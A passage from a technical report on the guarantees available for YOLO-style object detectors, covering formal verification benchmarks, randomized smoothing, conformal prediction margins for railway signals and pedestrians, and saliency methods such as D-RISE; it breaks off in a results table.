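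The exact minimum over the same four intervals is 0.64, which proves that the 0.5 threshold is met. This minimum is exact only for those intervals. In the network itself, the edges may never all move inwards at once, so the true worst case could be higher.

### Forty approaches to Reykjavik

Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA tested both methods on a runway detector. They used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavik's domestic airport in clear weather, taken from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away and reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. The network had three convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, and it output only the four coordinates of a single box. It had no confidence score, classes or NMS, so it couldn't report that there was no runway.

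A box counts as stable here if its IoU with the true box provably stays at 0.5 or more. The table shows the percentage of boxes proved stable when every pixel value can change independently by up to the stated amount. CROWN is a form of linear bound propagation, and CROWN-IBP combines linear and interval bounds and needs less computation.

| Bounds on the network | Bounds on the IoU | Noise 0.0004 | Noise 0.0006 | Noise 0.0008 |
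|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | step by step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | exact | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | step by step | 25.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| CROWN | exact | 97.2 | 75.0 | 27.8 |

(The percentages fit 36 boxes rather than 40. For example, 35 out of 36 is 97.2%.) Pure interval bounds on the network proved nothing at any of these noise levels. The exact IoU method made a large difference, and its running time was negligible compared with the time needed to bound the network.

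The amounts of noise are tiny. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 256 levels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart. The proofs at 0.0004 therefore cover changes of up to a tenth of a level, too small for the image file to record. At a fifth of a level, nearly three quarters of the boxes had no proof. Some of those may still be stable, because Cohen and colleagues used bound propagation without branching, which can fail to prove that a stable box is stable.

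Proofs succeeded more often for changes that affect the whole image in the same way. When brightness could shift by up to 0.004, or one level, the best method proved 94.4% of the boxes stable. At two levels, it proved 66.7%. A passing cloud would change the brightness by far more than two levels.

Along one simulated approach, however, a brightness change of only 0.002 was enough to lower the guaranteed IoU to 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway and the runway's bounding box was therefore small. Cohen and colleagues suggest adding a safety net or training the network so that its stability is easier to prove. They also ask at what distance the detector should be stable, and with what IoU. A requirement would have to specify both before any proof could satisfy it.

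A landing system needs more than a bounding box around the runway, so in one published design a second network finds the runway's corners inside the box. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with another group's proofs for a network of this kind. Their detector was provably stable on all images up to a noise level of 0.0002, but the second network was provably stable only up to 0.00000001, so the combined guarantee holds only up to that lower level.

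### A small YOLO in competition

Research groups compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. A correct answer earns 10 points, running out of time earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, won in 2025 and 2026.

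The 2026 competition included a version of YOLOv2. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the designers of this version replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one and trained it on adversarial examples. The output has the same format as the original's, but the input is only 52 by 52 pixels. Shrinking a 416-pixel image to this size would reduce a pedestrian 40 pixels wide to 5 pixels, and a more distant one 10 pixels wide to little more than one pixel.

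The tools had an average of five minutes for each of 72 problems:

| Tool | Problems proved, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 |
| Vibecheck | 64 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 |
| PyRAT | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 8 |

No tool found a counterexample. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without branching, so the gap between 8 and 66 roughly shows how much branch-and-bound contributes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

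These are good results for a real, if reduced, detector architecture, but the property is weak. It requires that, under any permitted noise, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence score above a set threshold. It applies to the network's raw output, before NMS, and the published description gives no minimum IoU. It also doesn't restrict the other 844 boxes. A detector could satisfy it and still make the car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, or miss a second person standing next to the first.

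A second YOLO benchmark in the same competition was easier because only two input quantities varied. Four tools solved all 39 problems, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for the other 28.

Larger detectors remain difficult to verify. In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) studied a detector based on YOLOX that finds harbour walls in sonar images from an underwater vehicle. They defined two precise properties, one for random noise and one for dark lines like those that appear when waves lift the sonar out of the water. They couldn't verify either property with the computers they had. Instead, they used attacks to search for counterexamples and treated a property as satisfied if they found none within two minutes. They acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee, but retraining on the counterexamples made the detector slightly more robust.

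### What makes a network hard to verify?

It would be natural to blame the size of the network, but the competition suggests otherwise.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried to verify them, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 properties and refuting 47.

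VGG-16 is an image classifier with more than twice as many parameters as the largest YOLO26 model, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its benchmark properties. The vision transformers were much harder to verify, though they have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16. This is partly because some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, while the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the problems that simple methods could solve.

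A third benchmark, Relusplitter, gives more direct evidence. It rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more undecided neurons, meaning neurons whose inputs can be either positive or negative. The rewritten network is harder to verify. So the number of undecided neurons matters more than the number of parameters, and the number of undecided neurons depends on how the network was trained and how much noise the property allows. A large detector may therefore be easier to verify for a tiny ε than a small detector is for a realistic one.

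Developers can train a network to have tighter bounds, but the network becomes less accurate. In one 2026 benchmark, an image classifier trained this way for noise of up to two brightness levels classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and its designers could prove stability for 66.0%. For noise of up to eight levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same images correctly. If detectors behave similarly, training one this way would allow proofs about slightly altered images but make it miss more pedestrians in ordinary ones. That would make it a poor choice for automatic braking unless the loss of accuracy were much smaller.

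ACAS Xu also differs from a detector in its inputs, and faster tools cannot remove that difference. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write requirements that cover whole regions of the input space. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Nobody can write such a requirement for pedestrians in terms of pixel values, so proofs about detectors start from individual photographs.

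### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works without analysing the network's internal layers. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median of each box coordinate. If an attacker alters the original image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still largely overlaps with the old one, so the median can't move far.

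Let r be the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The new median is guaranteed to lie between two quantiles of the old outputs, Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If r equals σ, these are the 16% and 84% quantiles. In the earlier example, suppose the predicted left edge is below −1 in 16% of the noisy copies and below 1 in 84% of them. The median left edge then stays between −1 and 1 under every alteration of that size. If the same holds for the other three edges, the exact method guarantees an IoU of at least 0.64.

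Because smoothing uses only the detector's inputs and outputs, it works for a full-size YOLO, whatever activation functions it uses. Developers need rules for matching boxes between noisy copies of the image and for handling copies in which a box is missing. They also have to estimate the quantiles from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with, say, 99.9% confidence instead of certainty.

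The main practical drawback is time. At the 67 frames per second that Redmon and Farhadi reported for YOLOv2, running the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of one image takes about 30 seconds. Developers can't do this calculation in advance, because the guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, which takes the median over noisy copies of every image it processes. The noise also makes detection less accurate.

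Smoothing also covers only small alterations. Suppose the limit r is 0.25 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 519,168 input numbers of YOLOv2, this allows each to change by 0.00035, again less than a tenth of a brightness level. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 makes a total change of about 17 on the same measure, almost 70 times the limit. Smoothing with this amount of noise would therefore give no guarantee against the roadside patterns that worried Willers and colleagues.

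### From one photograph to the whole road

All these guarantees concern small changes to images that developers already have, whereas conformal prediction gives statistical guarantees about new images. A braking car moves almost half a metre between consecutive frames, which changes the image by much more than the proofs allow. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, MetaRoom, covers camera movement for networks that recognize objects in rooms. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

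Developers could still use local proofs as a stricter kind of test. An ordinary test checks whether the detector finds the pedestrian in one image, while a local proof also covers every slightly altered version of that image. The 3/n rule applies to both, with n as the number of original images, so proofs around 30,000 images give no tighter limit on the failure rate than 30,000 ordinary tests do. They also give no more evidence about other weather.

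What a proof establishes also depends on what it compares the detector's output with. Cohen and colleagues measure the IoU with the true box, so a detector that misses the runway fails their test even without noise. Other definitions only require the output to stay the same when noise is added, so a detector that misses a pedestrian both with and without noise counts as stable.

A more ambitious approach replaces pixel noise with a description of the scene. In another 2026 benchmark, cGAN, one network generates an image of the road with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. A verification tool can treat the two as one network with five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A proof then covers a range of distances and surroundings, which is much closer to the language of an ODD. The best tools solved 20 of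 the 21 problems, but they proved only 8 properties and refuted 12. The ranges were small, and a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a wet road or a partly hidden vehicle, the proof doesn't cover those cases. Developers would have to show by other means that the generated images represent the real road, as they must with simulation.

### Proofs and rounding errors

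Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A convolution adds thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. Rounding could therefore push a score below 0.5 even if a proof shows that it stays above 0.5 by a margin of 0.000001.

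This problem also affects the competition's own scoring. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If an output violated the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample received its points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise another tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that their reference calculation is also subject to rounding.

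A tool can allow for rounding errors by widening its bounds at every step. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, does this, but the guarantee in its 2026 description covers only calculations on a CPU. PyRAT competed that year on a machine with a GPU, so its 50 YOLO proofs may not be protected against rounding errors. A proof about the original network also doesn't automatically apply to the version converted for the car's own chip, which often uses less precise numbers.

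Verification tools also contain ordinary bugs. On the main benchmarks of the 2026 verification competition, the organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers can catch a false proof only if they know the right answer or another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. These proofs may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the competition was unlikely to reveal a mistake on this one because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

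ISO 26262 requires software tools, including verification tools, to be assessed, which could be difficult for programs this complex. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 with no recorded errors, was largely written by an AI coding assistant over two months. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much smaller and simpler than the tool that found the proof.

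## What can be guaranteed statistically about its boxes?

A guarantee about new images has to be statistical, unlike the formal proofs. The confidence score attached to each box resembles a probability, but it guarantees nothing by itself.

### Why a score of 0.8 is not an 80% chance

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 800 of every 1,000 boxes with scores near 0.8 are correct. Evaluators measure calibration error by grouping boxes by score, finding the gap between the average score and the share of correct boxes in each group, and averaging the gaps. If one group has 100 boxes with an average score of 0.9 and 80 are correct, its gap is 0.10. If a second group has 100 boxes with an average score of 0.5 and 45 are correct, its gap is 0.05, and the calibration error across the two groups is 0.075.

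Ordinary training does not force the scores to be calibrated. Calibration also depends on the IoU level at which a box counts as correct. Raising the level from 0.5 to 0.75 makes fewer boxes correct but leaves their scores unchanged, so a detector calibrated at 0.5 is overconfident at 0.75. Developers can correct this by replacing each score with the share of similarly scored boxes that are correct on held-out images.

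Even perfect calibration would not be enough, because it concerns only the boxes the detector returns. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m stayed well calibrated at night while missing most of the people.

The share of objects a detector finds at a given threshold has to be measured. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) measured it for YOLO11n, the smallest YOLO11 model, on COCO photographs of people, vehicles and street objects. They left out objects that fill less than a thousandth of the image, and counted an object as found if a box of the right class covered at least a set fraction of it.

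| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept per image | Found (half covered) | Found (60% covered) | Found (70% covered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27.1 | 94.3% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 89.9% | 88.8% | 86.5% |
| 0.20 | 4.4 | 80.5% | 78.9% | 76.3% |

Nobody could have worked out these percentages from the thresholds alone.

### The 90th smallest of 99

Conformal prediction turns measurements on held-out images into a guarantee. Suppose a program reads the colour of a railway signal from the part of the image inside the detector's box, so the box must contain the whole signal. Developers collect labelled images that the detector did not train on, called the calibration set, and pair each true box with the predicted one. For each pair, they calculate how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box:

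R = max(x̂₁ − x₁, ŷ₁ − y₁, x₂ − x̂₂, y₂ − ŷ₂),

where (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are the true box's top left and bottom right corners, and the hats mark the predicted box. If the true box runs from (100, 50) to (140, 150) and the predicted one from (103, 48) to (142, 145), the four differences are 3, −2, −2 and 5. The bottom edge is the worst, so R is 5 pixels.

With 99 such values and a permitted error rate of 10%, the developers sort the values and take the 90th smallest. If it is 8 pixels, the program adds 8 pixels to every side of every future box. This is enough for the next signal if its own R, when added to the list, is among the lowest 90 of the 100 values. If the 100 values are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With n calibration boxes and a permitted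 error rate α, the developers take the value ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The argument does not depend on any property of the network, so it works for a YOLO model of any size without retraining. Only α sets the minimum sample size. An error rate of 10% needs at least 9 boxes, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. At these minimums, the margin equals the largest error among the boxes. Ruling out rare failures therefore still takes as much data as it does in ordinary testing.

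The enlarged box is guaranteed to contain the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α, averaged over both the random choice of calibration set and the next case. The long-run success rate varies from one calibration set to another. For sets of 99 independent boxes, it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%, so 87% would be unremarkable. With 1,000 boxes, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. The guarantee also applies only to the average future case, and only if future cases resemble the calibration data.

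### Signals beside the track

The first of these railway detectors came from researchers at the French national railway company, SNCF, and several partners. High-speed lines display signals in the driver's cab, but equipping secondary lines the same way would cost too much, so drivers there still look for lights beside the track. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) used 1,395 images from 25 videos of train journeys, including 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. The detector was DiffusionDet, which starts from random boxes and refines them step by step.

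Without margins, the predicted boxes fully contained only 10.6% of the signals that the detector found. With a target of 90%, margins in pixels raised this share to 92.1%, and margins proportional to box size raised it to 89.4%. The proportional margins made the average box 2.26 times as large in area.

Pixel and proportional margins suit different tasks. Adding 8 pixels to each side of a 40-by-100-pixel pedestrian box increases its area by 62%, but the same margin makes a 10-by-25-pixel box more than four times as large. Proportional margins avoid this, but they add a lot of space around nearby objects. An earlier pedestrian study preferred pixel margins for that reason.

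*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) used a larger dataset of 3,414 images from 41 lines. The earlier method calculated a separate margin for each edge at a quarter of the permitted error rate, which is usually too cautious. This study used the single R above instead. "Stretch" measures how much the margins enlarge a box. It is the square root of the ratio of the new area to the old, so a stretch of 2 means that a square box's sides double. With pixel margins, the change reduced DiffusionDet's average stretch from 1.88 to 1.53.

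YOLOv5m had an even lower stretch, 1.35, but this was because it returned only a few boxes, which were accurate. The signals it missed had no predicted box and so no R, and were left out of the calculation. A detector can therefore get smaller margins by missing difficult objects. If it finds 80% of signals and its enlarged boxes contain 90% of those, the boxes contain only 72% of all signals.

### Making missed objects count

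Conformal risk control accounts for missed objects by replacing "contained or not" with a loss between 0 and 1 for each image, such as the share of signals that are not entirely inside a box. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the developers choose the smallest margin for which the 99 losses add up to at most 9. Even if the next image has the worst possible loss of 1, the average over all 100 images is at most (9 + 1)/100 = 0.1. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 10%.

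The table shows the average stretch with pixel margins in the second railway study. The last column uses a milder loss, the average share of each signal's area outside the boxes.

| Detector | Detected signals only | All signals, whole | All signals, by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | impossible | impossible |
| DETR | 1.81 | impossible | impossible |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
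| YOLOv5m, trained further on signals | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, trained further on signals | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

"Impossible" means that the detector returned no box at all for too many of the images with signals, at the confidence threshold of 0.3 that Andéol and colleagues had set, so enlarging its boxes could not meet the target. YOLOv5m met the target after further training, but a box 20 pixels across would typically grow to about 260. The loss counts a missed signal as covered if the enlarged boxes around other things contain it, and very large boxes often do. The guarantee still holds in that case, but a program that has to read one signal's colour could do little with such a large box.

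### Threshold, margin and class together

Lowering the confidence threshold would usually be a better response to missed objects than enlarging the remaining boxes. But changing the threshold changes which boxes need margins, and ordinary conformal risk control can set only one number. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to set the threshold, the margin and a cutoff for classes. Each box then gets a set of possible classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", instead of a single class.

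The method sets the threshold first. One of its losses is 1 if the detector keeps fewer boxes than the image has objects, and 0 otherwise. A milder version measures the size of the shortfall. Both losses only count boxes, so both would be 0 if the detector put three boxes on lampposts in an image of three pedestrians. The next step exposes such errors, because a box on a lamppost needs a very large margin to cover a pedestrian.

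In that second step, the method chooses the margin and the class cutoff separately, each with its own loss. The first step calculates two slightly different thresholds. The method uses the stricter one, which keeps fewer boxes, to calibrate the second step, and applies the more lenient one to new images. The detector therefore keeps at least as many boxes as it did during calibration, which usually lowers the losses or leaves them the same. An extra box can occasionally raise a loss by changing which prediction the program pairs with an object, so the method substitutes a slightly larger loss that never rises as boxes are added. If the limits are 5% for position and 5% for class, the combined error is at most 10% on average.

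Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO with YOLOv8x and DETR, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. In the main DETR results, with a limit of 10%, the measured combined error was between 8.3% and 10.0%. But the usefulness of the output depended heavily on how the program paired true objects with predictions:

| Pairing rule (DETR, 10% limit) | Stretch | Classes per box |
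|---|---|---|
| A variant of IoU | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Smallest margin needed | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest score for the true class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of margin and class | 1.40 | 8.7 |

COCO has 80 classes, so a set of 44 classes is almost uninformative. The mixed rule is the most usable, though nine possible classes is still a lot for a program that must decide whether to brake. In all four rows, an average of 26 boxes per image were kept, while COCO images have about seven labelled objects.

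At a limit of 20%, YOLOv8x kept fewer boxes than DETR (15 against 24 with the strict counting loss) but needed larger margins. To contain whole objects, its stretch was 3.9, compared with 1.3 for DETR. These are the best results from many combinations of settings. A developer who chose settings by comparing such results would need fresh calibration images, because the guarantee assumes that nobody chose the settings by looking at the data.

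The method also does not limit false boxes. It requires a loss that never rises as the threshold falls, but lowering the threshold can either raise or lower precision. For the braking car, the method can therefore limit missed pedestrians but not unnecessary braking.

### Ninety per cent of objects, twelve boxes

Bao and colleagues used the same statistical idea to decide how many of YOLO11n's boxes to keep. They ranked up to 100 boxes per image by confidence and required that, for 90% of objects, at least one kept box of the right class cover 60% of the object. For each calibration object, they found the rank of the first such box, then sorted these ranks to set the cutoff.

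Across 100 random splits of the images, the detector found 90.0% of the test objects, exactly the target. It kept an average of 12.4 boxes per image, with a median of about 6. The method in effect set a confidence threshold between 0.02 and 0.05. A variant that adapts the threshold to each image lowered the median to 3.3 boxes but raised the average to 17.3, because it kept very many boxes for difficult images.

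A more cautious method in the same experiment kept 83 boxes per image, apparently everything on the list, and still found only 95.2% of the objects. So with this detector and a list of 100 boxes, no confidence threshold could reach 99%. The 90% figure has a smaller problem too, because objects in the same photograph share light and surroundings and so do not strictly meet the condition of exchangeability. The results suggest that this did little harm here.

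### Frames from one drive

Exchangeability is a much bigger problem for video. If a detector succeeds in every frame of nine drives and fails in every frame of a tenth drive of the same length, its average success rate is 90%, which hides the complete failure on the tenth. The railway researchers kept their images at least three seconds apart, and later five, to reduce the dependence between them. A working train also has to process the frames in between, and Andéol and colleagues describe guarantees for continuous streams as an open theoretical challenge.

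*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to extend the guarantee to every frame of an encounter. The first divides the permitted error among the frames. If a pedestrian is visible for 60 frames, a total error of 10% leaves one in 600 per frame, which requires at least 599 recorded encounters, and over long periods the margins become too wide to use. The second treats a whole encounter as one case. Developers record the largest R in each encounter and apply the usual rule. With this method, 99 encounters are enough to guarantee that the box contains the pedestrian in every frame of 90% of encounters, although their 5,940 labelled frames count as only 99 cases.

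Geng and colleagues narrow the margins by calibrating separately for different states of the vehicle because, for example, a camera's images may blur at high speed. They report tighter safety limits than a method based on time alone, for a simulated car with a camera and a small racing car with a laser scanner. Neither car used an object detector, and the approach requires a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves.

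The margins lose their guarantee if the car drives somewhere unlike the places in the calibration set, and no repair of this kind restores it. Developers can recalibrate for a new region or camera with some hundreds of labelled images and very little computing, without retraining the network.

### The average can hide the night

A guarantee that the enlarged boxes contain 90% of pedestrians overall can hold even if they contain only 33% at night. If 95% of the pedestrians a car encounters appear by day and the boxes contain 93% of those, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.33 = 0.90. A 90% rate for every individual image would be better, but Andéol and colleagues cite a proof that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

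Developers could calibrate separately for each group, for example by calculating one margin from daytime images and another from night images, and each margin would have its own guarantee. Each group needs enough data, at least 99 cases for an error rate of 1%, and the car has to identify which group applies. It can tell day from night with a light sensor, but it cannot choose a margin for wheelchair users unless it has already recognized one. Developers also cannot calibrate for a group they have not thought of.

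Developers can also scale each box's margin using a second method that estimates how uncertain the box's position is, so that uncertain boxes grow a lot and clear ones hardly at all. This makes the boxes more useful on average, but the guarantee still covers only the average case, and the estimate may be wrong for the unusual pedestrians who need an accurate one.

### When the boxes become too large

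Poor labels can also inflate the margins. COCO's annotators sometimes drew a box around each animal in a group and sometimes drew one box around the whole group. Andéol and colleagues show a photograph of two zebras in which DETR had learned this inconsistency and returned a third box around both. If the calibration labels are inconsistent in this way, a correct prediction can appear to need a very large margin, which enlarges every future box.

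For a program that reads a signal, a slightly oversized box does little harm. It matters more for a braking car, because the enlarged box around someone standing on the pavement may extend into the car's path. A box 40 pixels wide, stretched by a factor of 1.5, reaches about 10 pixels further on each side. If the braking software treats that extra width as a person in the road, the car brakes unnecessarily, which is also a hazard. If the developers tell the software to ignore the outer part of the box, they lose the guarantee they added the margin to get.

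## Do explanation methods make a detector inspectable?

Neither a proof nor a conformal margin explains why a detector put a box where it did. Suppose a pedestrian detector relies partly on zebra crossings. It may still test well, because most people in the test images are near one. An explanation could help an assessor discover this wrong cue, or find out after an accident why the detector missed a particular person. For a safety case, the assessor would most like support for a general claim, such as that the detector recognises people by their bodies wherever they are. A single image can expose a wrong cue, but the general claim also covers images that nobody has looked at.

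### Grad-CAM on YOLO and SSD

Most explanation methods for detectors produce a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on an output. Grad-CAM, probably the best known, uses the feature maps of a late layer. It calculates how fast a class score, such as the one for "person", would change if each value in those maps rose slightly, then averages these rates, called gradients, over each map to get its weight. It adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with 0. For example, if two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears bright. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which becomes 0, and stays dark.

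This is quick, but the result is coarse. On YOLOv2's final grid, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide is little more than one cell across. A bright cell also doesn't mean that the pixels directly under it mattered most, because each value in a late layer depends on a much larger part of the image.

Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. When Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues applied it to YOLOv3 in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), the maps highlighted every object of a similar class, not just the one they had asked about. Researchers have tried to fix this by adapting Grad-CAM. *Explaining YOLO* (2022) builds it into YOLO to explain individual boxes, using both objectness and class probability. *G-CAME* (2023) adds a Gaussian weighting to concentrate the map on one object. *Explaining What Machines See* covers Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM,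 a version for SSD that takes position into account.

*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) also produces a separate map for each detection and uses the maps to improve NMS. If two overlapping boxes have similar maps, they are probably duplicates. If the maps differ, the boxes may belong to two people walking shoulder to shoulder, and ordinary NMS would delete one of the boxes.

Gradient maps take little compute, so developers can produce thousands of them and look for wrong cues. Developers could also use them to study a person YOLO missed, because YOLO scores hundreds of candidate boxes in every image. They could start from the low-scoring candidate nearest the missed person. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that these methods cannot explain a missed object because there is no detection to start from, but that claim is too strong for YOLO.

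### D-RISE, step by step

Petsiuk and colleagues instead propose D-RISE, which needs no access to the network's internal values. It hides random parts of the image, reruns the detector and records which parts were visible when the detector still made the same detection. The random masks come from *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko's method for classifiers.

The user chooses a target, which is a box with a class. For each masked image, the program compares every box the detector outputs with the target by multiplying three numbers: the IoU of the two boxes, the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, and the output box's objectness. The highest product becomes the mask's weight, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of all the masks.

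Suppose the target is a pedestrian on a zebra crossing in front of a wall. Four masks each leave two parts of the scene visible:

| Visible parts | IoU | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body and legs | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Upper body and crossing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Legs and wall | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Crossing and wall | no matching box | – | – | 0 |

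The upper body was visible under the first two masks, so it gets 0.72 + 0.40 = 1.12. The legs get 0.92, the crossing 0.40 and the wall 0.20. The crossing appears twice as important as the wall, which might worry an assessor. But the crossing was visible together with the upper body, while the wall was visible only with the legs.

Two more masks cover the missing pairs. If the upper body and wall together score 0.40, and the legs and crossing together score 0.20, the totals become 1.52 for the upper body, 1.12 for the legs, and 0.60 each for the crossing and the wall. The crossing and the wall now have equal totals, so the apparent wrong cue resulted from the chance selection of the first four masks.

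A real image has far more parts, so averaging out such accidents takes thousands of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues typically used 5,000, each made from a 16-by-16 grid whose cells stayed visible with a probability of 0.5. This took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. For YOLOv3, explaining all 60 frames of a two-second encounter would take 70 minutes, which is acceptable in an accident investigation but too slow for use in a moving car. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) presents a variant, D-CLOSE, that reportedly needs less computation than D-RISE and gives better maps.

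Applying D-RISE to a product can also mean changing what it measures. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) used it on YOLOv8 models that monitor a workspace shared by people and a robot arm. Ultralytics' standard software returns only the most likely class for each box, not the full list of probabilities, so they left the class term out of the D-RISE formula. As a result, a box that changed from "human" to "gripper" without moving would still count as a match.

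Adding up masks can also obscure how parts work together. If either the head or the legs is enough for a detection, hiding just one changes nothing. A method that hides one part at a time would rate both as unimportant. For this reason, *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) proposes measuring the joint effect of groups of patches.

### A planted dot and a missed backpack

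Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether D-RISE can find a wrong cue by planting one in the training data. They added a coloured dot to a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the COCO training images, then trained YOLOv3 on them. On unaltered test images, average precision was about 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs than with a normally trained model. When they placed a dot elsewhere in an image, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant that wasn't there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot.

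This is good evidence that D-RISE can find a small, visible cue with a fixed position. It is weaker evidence that D-RISE can find cues that are spread out or hard to see. A saliency map shows where in the image the detector was sensitive, but not which property it was sensitive to. If a detector finds people only when their coats contrast with the background, the map will highlight the coats, just as it would for a detector that recognises bodies.

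D-RISE can also help diagnose failures, because the target doesn't have to be a box that the detector returned. For a backpack that the detector missed, the map highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the network had picked up relevant features and that the failure probably happened later, perhaps in NMS. A map with no clear bright region would suggest that the network had not learned to recognise the object. In another case the detector mistook a television for a microwave, and comparing the maps for the two classes pointed to the surroundings as the cause. These explanations are hypotheses. A developer could test the last one by pasting the television into an image of a different room.

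Some explanation methods cannot show whether a detector relies on an object's surroundings. *You Only Explain Once* (2023), which covers YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN, requires each explanation to lie inside the detected box. This gives tidy pictures, but they cannot show an assessor that a detector relies on the road next to a pedestrian. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors often use such context, for example a tap above a sink.

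### Deletion and insertion

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, requires a faithful explanation to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Nobody knows the correct regions for a trained detector, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. The deletion test removes pixels in the order the explanation ranks them, from most to least important, and plots the detector's score. If the explanation is faithful, the score should drop early, which makes the area under the curve small.

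Suppose the whole image of the four-part scene scores 0.80. Removing the upper body, legs, crossing and wall in that order gives scores of 0.20, 0, 0 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.15. Removing them in the opposite order might give scores of 0.80, 0.72, 0.40 and 0, with an area of 0.58. The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

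Petsiuk and colleagues compared three methods on YOLOv3's detections in COCO. The "pointing game" score in the table is the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside the object's true box.

| Method | Pointing game | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 73.0% | 0.0464 | 0.4561 |
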